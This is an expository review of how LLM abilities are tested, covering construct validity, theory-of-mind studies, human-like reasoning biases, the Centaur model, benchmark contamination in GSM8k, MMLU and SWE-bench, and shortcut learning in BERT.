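A psychologist asks a few questions to learn about abilities the questions don't cover. This is risky with models whose success in mathematics was a poor guide to how well they did research. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the general ability it is named for. Mitchell gives the example of a test of analogical reasoning in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture of hers. Such a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores predict how well the test-taker reasons by analogy elsewhere.

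A test can be valid for one group and useless for another. A vocabulary test is a fair guide to a person's general education because people who know many rare words have usually read a lot. A dictionary app would get full marks without being well educated.

*How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) names two assumptions that examiners make about people but cannot yet make about models: that the test-taker has not memorised vast amounts of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers correctly can apply the same understanding to new situations. After a business-school professor reported that ChatGPT did well on his final exam, Mitchell took a question on which it had earned an A+ and wrote another that tested the same concept in different words. ChatGPT's reply was incoherent, and a student whose two answers differed that much would make the professor suspect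 cheating.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a more extreme case. Researchers test whether a child or an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. The child or animal passes if it reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but the test would still be sensible for children.

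### How much a pass is worth

A pass, like a high exam score, is weaker evidence when a test-taker could easily have got it without the ability. If $A$ is again the hypothesis that the test-taker has the ability, Bayes' rule gives its probability after a pass:

$$P(A\mid \text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(\text{pass}\mid A)\,P(A)+P(\text{pass}\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}.$$

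Suppose, purely for illustration, that the examiner starts out undecided, so $P(A)=0.5$, and that test-takers with the ability pass 90% of the time. If those without it pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability of ability to $0.45/(0.45+0.025)$, or about 0.95. If those without it pass 70% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to $0.45/(0.45+0.35)$, or about 0.56, so the examiner learns very little. A failure is also less informative on the easier test, where it lowers the probability to 0.25, compared with about 0.10 on the harder one.

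For a person, years of research on a test may show that the chance of scoring well without the ability being tested is low. For a model, that chance depends heavily on the training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still have to work out a fourth problem, while the second may solve its next one by doing little more than completing a familiar pattern, even if nobody has published that exact problem.

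A model can also get the right answer from ordinary knowledge. In a story by Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen because that is where forks usually are. Once someone publishes examples that a model failed, developers can train the model on them, which raises its score on those examples without necessarily changing how it handles others.

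Researchers can lower the figure by writing new items and pairing each with a near-identical one that has a different answer. Hu and colleagues also recommend testing models with openly available parameters, because a company can change a closed model between one test and the next. But if the new items are longer or require unrelated knowledge, test-takers who have the ability will fail more often too, which lowers $P(\text{pass}\mid A)$.

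### GPT-3 and the classic puzzles

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, were among the first to test a large model on a set of classic psychology experiments. They gave GPT-3 twelve short scenarios. In one, a woman named Linda is outspoken and politically active, and GPT-3 had to choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and GPT-3 did too.

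GPT-3 answered six of the twelve questions correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as humanlike. Their criterion was generous because it counted both correct answers and common human mistakes. One of the six correct answers was to a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason that most people get wrong. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

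When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. They also altered a puzzle about a city where 15% of the taxis are blue and 85% are green, asking how likely a taxi in an accident was to be black. GPT-3 answered 20%. These mistakes are uncommon in people, and they suggest that some of GPT-3's success came from having these famous puzzles in its training data.

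Binz and Schulz therefore also used experiments that a program could generate afresh. In one, the player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. People deliberately try the machine they know less about when they have enough turns left to use what they learn. GPT-3 earned more than people did, but its choices showed no sign of this kind of exploration, which indicates that it was doing something different.

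### False beliefs and transparent bags

The longest argument over a psychology test has been about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. The standard test is the false-belief task. In one version, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to predict that she will expect chocolate. In another, a character leaves the room and somebody moves an object while he is away. The test-taker has to predict that he will look for it where he left it.

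In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave models new stories of both kinds. An early version, from February 2023, reported that the best model of the time did about as well as nine-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. He also argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. The second possibility would cast doubt on psychologists' research on children.

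The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He tested the same model, a version of GPT-3.5, on two of the stories, changing details so that the character's belief should change too. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that the character, Sam, believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself. Ullman also had to correct one result after finding that an accidental double space in the prompt had switched the model's answer from popcorn to chocolate.

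Ullman thinks failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 correctly and then can't do 213 × 261, it would be silly to say it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of his 40 tasks, and that a few failures cannot show how often a model would succeed. He added that a model might fail the story about the transparent bag because it didn't understand transparency, which has little to do with other minds.

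Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found evidence for Kosinski's explanation of that failure. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, they changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find where models went wrong, and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. But this can't explain why GPT-3.5 predicted that Sam would believe a label she had written herself and knew to be false. Ullman's multiplication example applies best to failures of this sort, which are hard to blame on anything except a lack of the ability being tested.

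Kosinski's later version was much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks contained a false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief was true, for instance because she had looked inside the bag. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version with the contents and the label (or the two hiding places) swapped. After each of the eight stories, the model answered one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. It solved the task only if it got all 16 answers right.

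The GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested scored 90% on the original tasks, 60% when Kosinski rewrote them, and 20% when he added true-belief controls, which also required it to recognise when a belief was true. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. A model that always assumed the character was wrong could not have scored 75%, so the controls ruled out that explanation, as Ullman's argument required, and GPT-4 still did fairly well.

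Ullman pointed out that Kosinski's dilemma doesn't follow even if a model passes every test. The tests may be valid for children but not for LLMs, because children hear far less language than an LLM reads and their minds probably have a different structure. This is a good reply, but a sceptic could also use it to avoid ever changing their mind. Ullman refused to propose a systematic set of altered stories because developers could train on it, and the resulting score would leave the basic question unanswered. His worry is reasonable, but it makes it hard to say what would convince him other than an examination of the model's internals.

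### When people take the altered tests

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not trouble people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this by giving similar alterations to 757 people, who failed half of them. The GPT models also did poorly. Hu and colleagues note that the models were still significantly worse than the people, though the gap was smaller than it had looked. They also point out that written stories contain hints that real scenes don't. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell the contents of a transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer included this and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label.

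Strachan and colleagues' study had 1,907 participants in all. Its main part compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on five kinds of social understanding. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony and hints and at explaining why characters in stories say things they don't literally mean. It was worse than people at recognising faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2, otherwise the weakest of the models, outperformed people on faux pas.

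The faux pas scores understated GPT-4's competence and overstated LLaMA2's. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible just after the friend has put them up, and the key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to tell. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so its earlier answers had been too cautious. The correct answer to the original question is always that the speaker didn't know, and further tests suggested that LLaMA2 tended to give that answer whatever the story said.

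### Newer models and harder tasks

These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested reasoning models including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1. The models were almost perfect on the classic false-belief stories and on the stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. Because Ullman's alterations had been public for years, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles. The models passed most of these too. Claude scored 71% when it could write out a chain of thought and 50% when it couldn't.

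Nearly all the models still failed on two kinds of altered item. In both, someone moves an object while a character is away, but the character could see its new location on returning, either because the containers are transparent or because the object is on top of them. Claude, R1 and Grok 3 mini scored zero on both kinds, and GPT-5 scored half marks on the transparent containers and zero on the other. De Haan and colleagues suspect that these items are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. But they didn't test people on them, and Strachan and colleagues' results make it unsafe to assume that people would find them easy. Ullman's originals also state that the character doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could lead a careful reader to the "wrong" answer.

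De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to models finding the right solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have learned a new way of reasoning about minds. In one item, Claude, answering without a chain of thought, said that a man would believe a false label he had written himself. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained the mistake. The error looks more like carelessness than a missing concept, although Claude may have taken the question as a hint that something was wrong.

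GPT-5 also lacks the curse of knowledge, a human bias in which people who know where an object really is tend to overestimate how likely someone else is to look there. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave models a task designed to bring out this bias, asking them to assign probabilities to the places where a character might look. GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the place that fitted the character's belief and 0% to the true location. Lacking the bias makes its answer better than people's but also less humanlike.

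Answering questions about a story is also easier in some ways than using theory of mind to achieve a goal. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model has to let her see it there and move it after she leaves. Harder goals involve what one character believes about another's beliefs, or several beliefs at once. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. The participants were 40 non-experts recruited online who had first passed two simple versions of the task. They used a click-and-drag display, while the models worked in text.

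The humans were more consistent than GPT-5 when the same problems appeared in different settings, such as a hospital, a military base or a wedding reception. The standard deviation of the success rate across settings, calculated from the published variances, was about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that the models' performance depends more on associations between words and does not come from a single general ability, the way people's performance seems to.

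Their comparison of acting with answering questions is more relevant to construct validity. For each false-belief task, where a model had to act to produce certain beliefs, they also asked it ordinary questions about a story in which the same beliefs came about. GPT-5 succeeded at the acting task on 74 of the 102 items (73%) where it failed the questions, and on 82% of the items where it answered them correctly. So its results on one test of theory of mind only slightly predicted its results on another with the same structure. The human participants did not answer the questions, so it is unclear how much more closely the two results would be correlated in people.

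This is hard to reconcile with Kosinski's evidence that models used a single ability to solve his two types of story. Scores on the two types had a correlation of 0.98 across his 11 models. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the later ones were better at almost everything, so nearly any two language tests would correlate strongly in such a group.

### Making the same mistakes as people

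Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of a shared process than shared successes. A teacher who sees the same unusual error in two students' work will suspect that they worked together, whereas matching correct answers may only mean that both students knew the material. LLMs share a well-documented weakness in human reasoning called content effects, in which people reason more accurately when the logical conclusion fits what they already believe.

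For example, someone might argue that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. The argument is invalid because the professors who read need not include any students, and people usually notice this. They are much more likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students write essays, because they believe the conclusion.

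In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The problems included simple inferences about size, arguments like the one about students, and Wason's cards. People and models did well on the simple inferences whatever the content. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, regardless of the logic. Even among arguments of the same type, those people found harder tended to be harder for the models too.

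Wason's puzzle becomes much easier for people when the rule is a familiar social one, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21." They readily see that they should check the 16-year-old's drink, which corresponds to turning over the 7. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the human participants, and the rule's content affected them even more than it affected people.

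The similarity counts in favour of a partly shared process, but the bias could also come from the training data. LLMs learn from text that people wrote, and a believable conclusion is often also a likely sentence. A model trained to predict likely sentences might favour such conclusions without going through anything like the human process. But people may also rely on what they expect to be true when the logic gets difficult, and Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that content effects in people come from simple learning too, in which case the two explanations overlap.

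Content effects have persisted since the models of 2022. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it compared still reasoned better when logic agreed with intuition. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews findings of similar effects in other kinds of logical inference and describes their mechanism as poorly understood. Since GPT-5 did not show the curse of knowledge, these results suggest that models share some human biases but not others, so shared mistakes are weak evidence that they reason like people in general.

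### Centaur and the limits of prediction

Hu and colleagues think much of the argument about theory of mind comes from confusing whether models perform as well as people with whether they work in a similar way. Most of the evidence in the models' favour concerns their answers, while most of the sceptics' altered tests are meant to show that models compute those answers differently from people. Both sides can be right, because a model could perform as well as a person by a different process.

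The same distinction is central to the dispute over Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and many colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. Centaur is an LLM trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The team collected more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, wrote out each experiment as text, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on the participants' choices. Given the instructions and what a participant has seen and done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice. In the slot-machine task, it predicts which machine the participant will try next, including when that choice is a poor one.

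In almost every case, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Its creators called it a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Predicting people's choices gives a model a stronger claim to human likeness than a high test score does, because a model that always chose the best option would predict people badly.

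Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers replied that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Centaur's training rewards it for assigning a high probability to the choice a person made, whether or not it reaches that prediction as a person would. Bowers and his colleagues also reported that Centaur could repeat far longer strings of digits than people can, who usually manage about seven. A model with humanlike memory should have had a similar limit.

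Binz and colleagues also have evidence from outside the experiments in the training data. Centaur still made good predictions when they changed the story around a task, changed the task's structure, or moved to a new kind of problem. After training, its internal activity also predicted activity in people's brains better than before. They then used Centaur to build simpler theories, by looking for choices that it predicted well and an existing theory did not, and then improving the theory.

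The successful transfer makes it unlikely that Centaur only memorised how people behave in particular experiments. The brain results are weaker evidence, because two systems that track the same features of a task can have related activity even if they use those features differently. Centaur can help improve theories even if it doesn't work like a person. It only has to reveal a pattern in people's choices that the current theory misses, which psychologists can then try to explain.

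## Benchmark contamination and memorised answers

Binz and colleagues could check whether Centaur had only memorised its experiments, because they knew which ones they had left out of its fine-tuning. People outside the AI companies rarely know what was left out of an LLM's training data. Most benchmarks are publicly available online, often with their answers, and developers train LLMs on much of the public internet. A high score may therefore partly reflect contamination.

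### From copies to shared methods

One problem in GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The most obvious form of contamination is a verbatim copy of this problem in the training data, perhaps with its answer, 624. A paraphrase or a French translation changes the wording but keeps the numbers and the answer. A less similar problem is how many loaves someone bakes in a year if they bake five for each of three neighbours four times a week. The answer is different, but it is still found by multiplying the three numbers together and then multiplying by 52.

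The baking problem would be fine in a school textbook, where the purpose of practice is to learn methods. Whether it counts as contamination in a model's training data depends on what GSM8k is supposed to measure. Such practice is fair if the benchmark measures skill at this sort of sum, but training on thousands of baking problems makes it a poor test of the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

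Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that remembering and solving are especially hard to tell apart in LLMs. A database returns a stored record exactly, but an LLM rebuilds an answer token by token from whatever in its training resembled the question, which he calls approximate retrieval. The result may be text that appears nowhere in the training data, or a memorised answer with mistakes in it, so an answer that isn't a copy may still not have come from working the problem out. He compares this with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers could once learn something about a candidate's reasoning from the answer, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

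His group tried to separate the two by giving GPT-4 planning problems about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of them. When the group disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software had no trouble. This is good evidence about GPT-4, but approximate retrieval is harder to test as a general theory of LLMs, because every problem resembles something in the training data if resemblance is defined loosely enough. The theory is informative only when it predicts which problems a model will fail.

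### Searching the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it built GPT-3, and for shared strings of 50 characters with GPT-4. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), such searches find copies but miss nearly everything else. The researchers studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar content. They then took the closest matches to each test item and had another model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They call pairs that meet this standard semantic duplicates, a term that covers both paraphrases and problems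 that share a method.

The best standard filter caught only 6.5% of the semantic duplicates of problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all the filters together caught less than 1%.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo's data and found semantic duplicates of at least 76% of the Codeforces test problems and all of the MBPP exercises. The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another function that does the same, which any large collection of Python code would contain. But the search also found verbatim copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed that error.

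When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can only search the web for benchmark questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They took nine questions per subject and flagged a question if the search results contained its correct answer and at least 30% of its eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions. The method shows that a question is online, but not that a model trained on it. Their most striking figure, 66.7% in philosophy, is based on only nine questions, six of which were flagged.

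### Asking the model to complete the test

Researchers can also test for contamination without access to the training data. They hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tell the model which option is right, and ask it to supply the hidden one. A capable model can work out a right answer, but it has little chance of guessing the exact wording of a wrong one. If it gets the wording right, it has probably seen the question before.

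Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models this way on their 513 questions. On average, the models reproduced 14% of the hidden options exactly and got at least half the words right in 46%. In a second version, the models had to restore one missing word in the question itself, and did so 47% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar counted either a half-match or a restored word as a sign of memorisation, and found such signs in 72.5% of questions on average.

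That figure probably overstates how much the models had memorised. People can often fill in a missing word in a sentence they have never read, and if three options are 10, 20 and 40, the fourth may well be 30. The paper compares the models with random guessing, but it also needed a control set of new questions in the same style. *DVBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that check chip designs, included a similar probe on newly written text. Four models tried to restore 120 hidden passages, and none got more than 5% exactly right. Passages are harder to guess than single words, so this isn't a baseline for MMLU, but it shows how much scores on such probes depend on the text used.

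One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it had the most half-matches. It also scored only 29% on a sample of ordinary MMLU questions, where the other models scored between 53% and 83% and guessing would give about 25%. A fault in how Reddy M and Karmakar's program read R1's answers seems a much more likely explanation than their conclusion that R1 had stored the questions in a "distributed" form.

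They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that named key things only indirectly. The models may have relied on memorised wording, or the rewording may have made the questions harder. GPT-4o did nine percentage points better on its own paraphrases. The biggest falls, about 20 points, were in law and ethics, and the paper links them to heavy contamination. But the law and ethics subjects tested, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, are not on its list of the 15 most contaminated subjects.

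Details that nobody could guess are much better evidence of memorisation. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, and a model has to fix each one so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about these tasks. Each reproduced the original human fix or exact task details for at least some bugs. Gemini 3 Flash gave one fix complete with line numbers after seeing only the task's ID. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. The MMLU study lacked this kind of control.

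OpenAI also audited 138 of the tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Such flaws increase the advantage of having seen a task in training. One test required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for, so a good programmer working from scratch could easily have fixed the bug and still failed. GPT-5.2 passed after its chain of thought mentioned that a later version of the software might have introduced this parameter.

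A model can train on a question without being able to recite it, so a failure to recite is weak evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

### Comparing problems by date

Researchers can check for contamination by comparing a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems. It solved 81% of the easy problems from before the cutoff and 12% of those from after it. On medium problems, its success rate fell from 44% to zero. Codeforces rates difficulty by how human competitors perform, so the newer problems were not simply harder for people. In The Yale Review, Mitchell cites a drop of this kind as a strong indication that GPT-4 had trained on the older problems.

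In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. GPT-4 did better on older problems that appeared more often, even after allowing for difficulty, but the number of appearances made no difference for newer ones. The effect was small on Codeforces, where each step up a logarithmic scale of appearances raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, each step raised the odds by 48%, and GPT-4 solved none of the newer puzzles. Memory of copied solutions would produce this pattern, whereas a general decline in the quality of new problems would not.

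Comparing results before and after a model's training cutoff is also an imperfect test, because developers sometimes train on later material and a new problem may reuse an old idea. The size of any drop also depends on where the problems come from. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports sharp drops for a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o on newer problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, but fairly stable results on problems from the contest site AtCoder. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate in the programming language Java fell from 52.0% to 32.8% on problems from after its cutoff, while its results in Haskell and OCaml, which are rarer in training data, did not fall. This is consistent with contamination, but the Haskell and OCaml results were already low and had less room to fall.

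### Writing a matched test

A newly written test avoids these problems if it is as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8k without help from LLMs. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one in the number of steps required and the size of the answers, and kept it private. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

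Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think strong enough models learn the method even when they have also seen the answers. They consider this more likely than the leading companies having cleaned their data more carefully, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral probably didn't clean the data for its largest model alone.

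Training on copies of the test could not explain all of the score inflation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have bigger drops in score, but there were many exceptions. One of the biggest drops was in a model that did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on synthetic solution steps, which may have taught it the benchmark's typical solutions without exposing it to the problems themselves.

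GSM1k cannot detect whether a model was trained on this type of problem, because its problems are the same type as those in GSM8k. If a developer trains a model on a million problems like the baking one, its scores on both benchmarks will rise.

### When practice helps with unseen questions

Spiesberger and colleagues tested this possibility by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in a benchmark and measuring its accuracy on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, accuracy on the unpractised half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the practised half. Accuracy on detective puzzles from a different benchmark stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved on new items from the same benchmark but not on a related one. A model like this would show no drop on a matched test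 such as GSM1k, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it reasons on other tasks.

The evidence that the improvement was shallow is weak. Olmo 3 barely beat the 24% expected from guessing on the detective puzzles, so a moderate improvement in its reasoning might not have shown up. On MBPP, practice with rewritten exercises also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. On ZebraLogic, practice with rewritten puzzles hardly helped, and one way of rewriting them made the model worse. The practice problems came with worked answers by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain on MuSR may come from the quality of those answers.

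To test whether realistic amounts of contamination matter, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP exercise. They then added duplicates of MuSR problems to ordinary training examples at the same rate per problem. In three models, accuracy on unseen MuSR problems was about 10 or 11 percentage points higher than after clean training. But they had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the realistic rate for that benchmark may be close to zero. They also duplicated 125 problems at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training set, which the models went through ten times. Part of the gap between the two versions of Olmo arose because the clean model became less accurate. Near-duplicates can evidently inflate results on unseen questions, but nobody knows how much they inflate those of the leading models.

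### How far a score can overstate ability

Suppose a model has seen a share $c$ of a test's items and answers those correctly at rate $a$, and answers the rest at rate $b$. Its score is

$$S = ca + (1-c)b,$$

so the score overstates $b$ by $S-b=c(a-b)$. If the model has seen 30% of the items and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the others, it scores 70.5%, which is 10.5 points too high. For a given score, the overstatement is greatest when the model gets every seen item right. Setting $a=1$ gives the lowest possible value of $b$, which is $(S-c)/(1-c)$ as long as $S$ is at least $c$.

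The average MMLU accuracy that Reddy M and Karmakar use is 74%. If models had seen the 13.8% of questions that the web search flagged, their accuracy on unseen questions, $b$, is at least 0.602/0.862, or about 70%, so contamination adds four points at most. The paper's figure of 4.0 points is almost exactly this maximum, but it is calculated rather than measured. The paper multiplies the accuracy by the contamination rate and then by a fixed 0.4, which here implies that the models got nearly all the contaminated questions right. If they had instead seen the 72.5% that the masking test flagged, $b$ could be as low as 5% with the same overall score. The estimate of $b$ therefore depends heavily on which detection method one trusts.

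*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) splits real scores this way. It counts a SWE-bench Verified bug as contaminated if the model could complete distinctive snippets from the project's code and if the human fix, or an equivalent, was still in that code just before the training cutoff. The highest-scoring system in the comparison, which ran on the model Doubao-Seed, fixed 394 of the 500 bugs. The table below divides its results, with the contaminated column calculated from the other two.

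| Estimated time to fix | All bugs | Contaminated bugs | Clean bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 45% (19 of 42) | 59% (10 of 17) | 36% (9 of 25) |
| Whole test | 79% | 81% | 75% |

By this method nearly two thirds of the test was contaminated ($c=0.652$), yet the score overstated $b$ by only about four points. The gap was larger on the harder bugs. All ten leading systems lost at least a fifth of their success rate on the bugs that take one to four hours. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely more on memory when problems get harder. They may be right, but the systems were mostly tested on the same 25 clean bugs, so all of them would show a drop if those bugs happened to be harder for some other reason.

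### What contamination can and cannot explain

Defenders of the models can point out that the strongest ones usually do well on fresh tests. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, a 2023 model lost 42.5% of its success rate when contaminated bugs were removed, while the best 2025 system lost only 5.2%. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), successful solutions to a newer set of programming tasks mostly did not resemble the human ones, although the human solutions were public. OpenAI, which replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro in its reports, found that the best success rate on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It had earlier found much less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. But these tasks are public, so memory may still account for some of the rise.

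Defenders also say that people study past exam papers. A student who works through ten years of them and then passes a new exam has learned something, and developers do much the same when they train on a benchmark's official practice items, as OpenAI did with the ARC grid puzzles. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls all such training cheating. But a student has time for only a few dozen past papers and must rely on general methods for everything else, so the same mark on a new paper predicts a student's performance in another subject better than it predicts a model's.

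Contamination is probably the main reason for GPT-4's results on old Codeforces problems, and it can easily account for a lead of a few points on an old public test. Memorised answers cannot explain why the leading models did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k, or how models solved problems that had no known answers. Practice on similar problems could still explain the GSM1k results, but this would cast doubt only on how general the models' ability is, not on their performance. Even an uncontaminated test doesn't show what process a model used, because new items written in the same way as old ones can contain the same accidental clues to the answer.

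## Shortcuts, altered problems and longer problems

Researchers found clues of this kind in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the test on which BERT came close to human scores. Each item has a short argument and two statements, and the test-taker chooses the statement that is consistent with the argument. In Mitchell and Krakauer's example, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. Statement A is that grand theft auto is a felony, and statement B is that it is not.

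A person can see that the argument uses the car thief as an example of a felon. The example is relevant only if stealing a car is a felony, so the answer is A. But words such as "not" also helped to predict the answer, so a model that had learned these correlations could score well without connecting the theft to the felony or the felony to the vote.

Suppose that a telltale word appears in one of the two statements in a share $k$ of the items, and that following it gives the right answer at rate $r$. A model that follows the word when it can and guesses otherwise scores

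$$S = kr + \frac{1-k}{2}.$$

If the word appears in 70% of the items ($k$ = 0.7) and points to the right answer in 80% of those ($r$ = 0.8), a model that follows the word and guesses on the other items scores 71%. A model that combines several such words can score higher. If someone rewrites the test so that the word points to the right answer only half the time, $r$ falls to 0.5 and the score to 50%. This is roughly what happened to BERT, which did about as well as guessing after researchers altered the items to remove these correlations.

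One way to remove them is to pair each item with a version that reverses the argument's claim. If the claim becomes "felons should not be allowed to vote" and the rest stays the same, statement B is the consistent one. Each statement is then right in one version and wrong in the other, so a model has to use the argument to choose between them.

BERT could do this without seeing any of the test items because the practice items contained the same telltale words. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that people taking such a test usually don't notice the correlations. Researchers usually look for undiscovered shortcuts by measuring robustness, which is whether a model performs equally well after a change to the problem that should not matter.

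### Likely and unlikely answers

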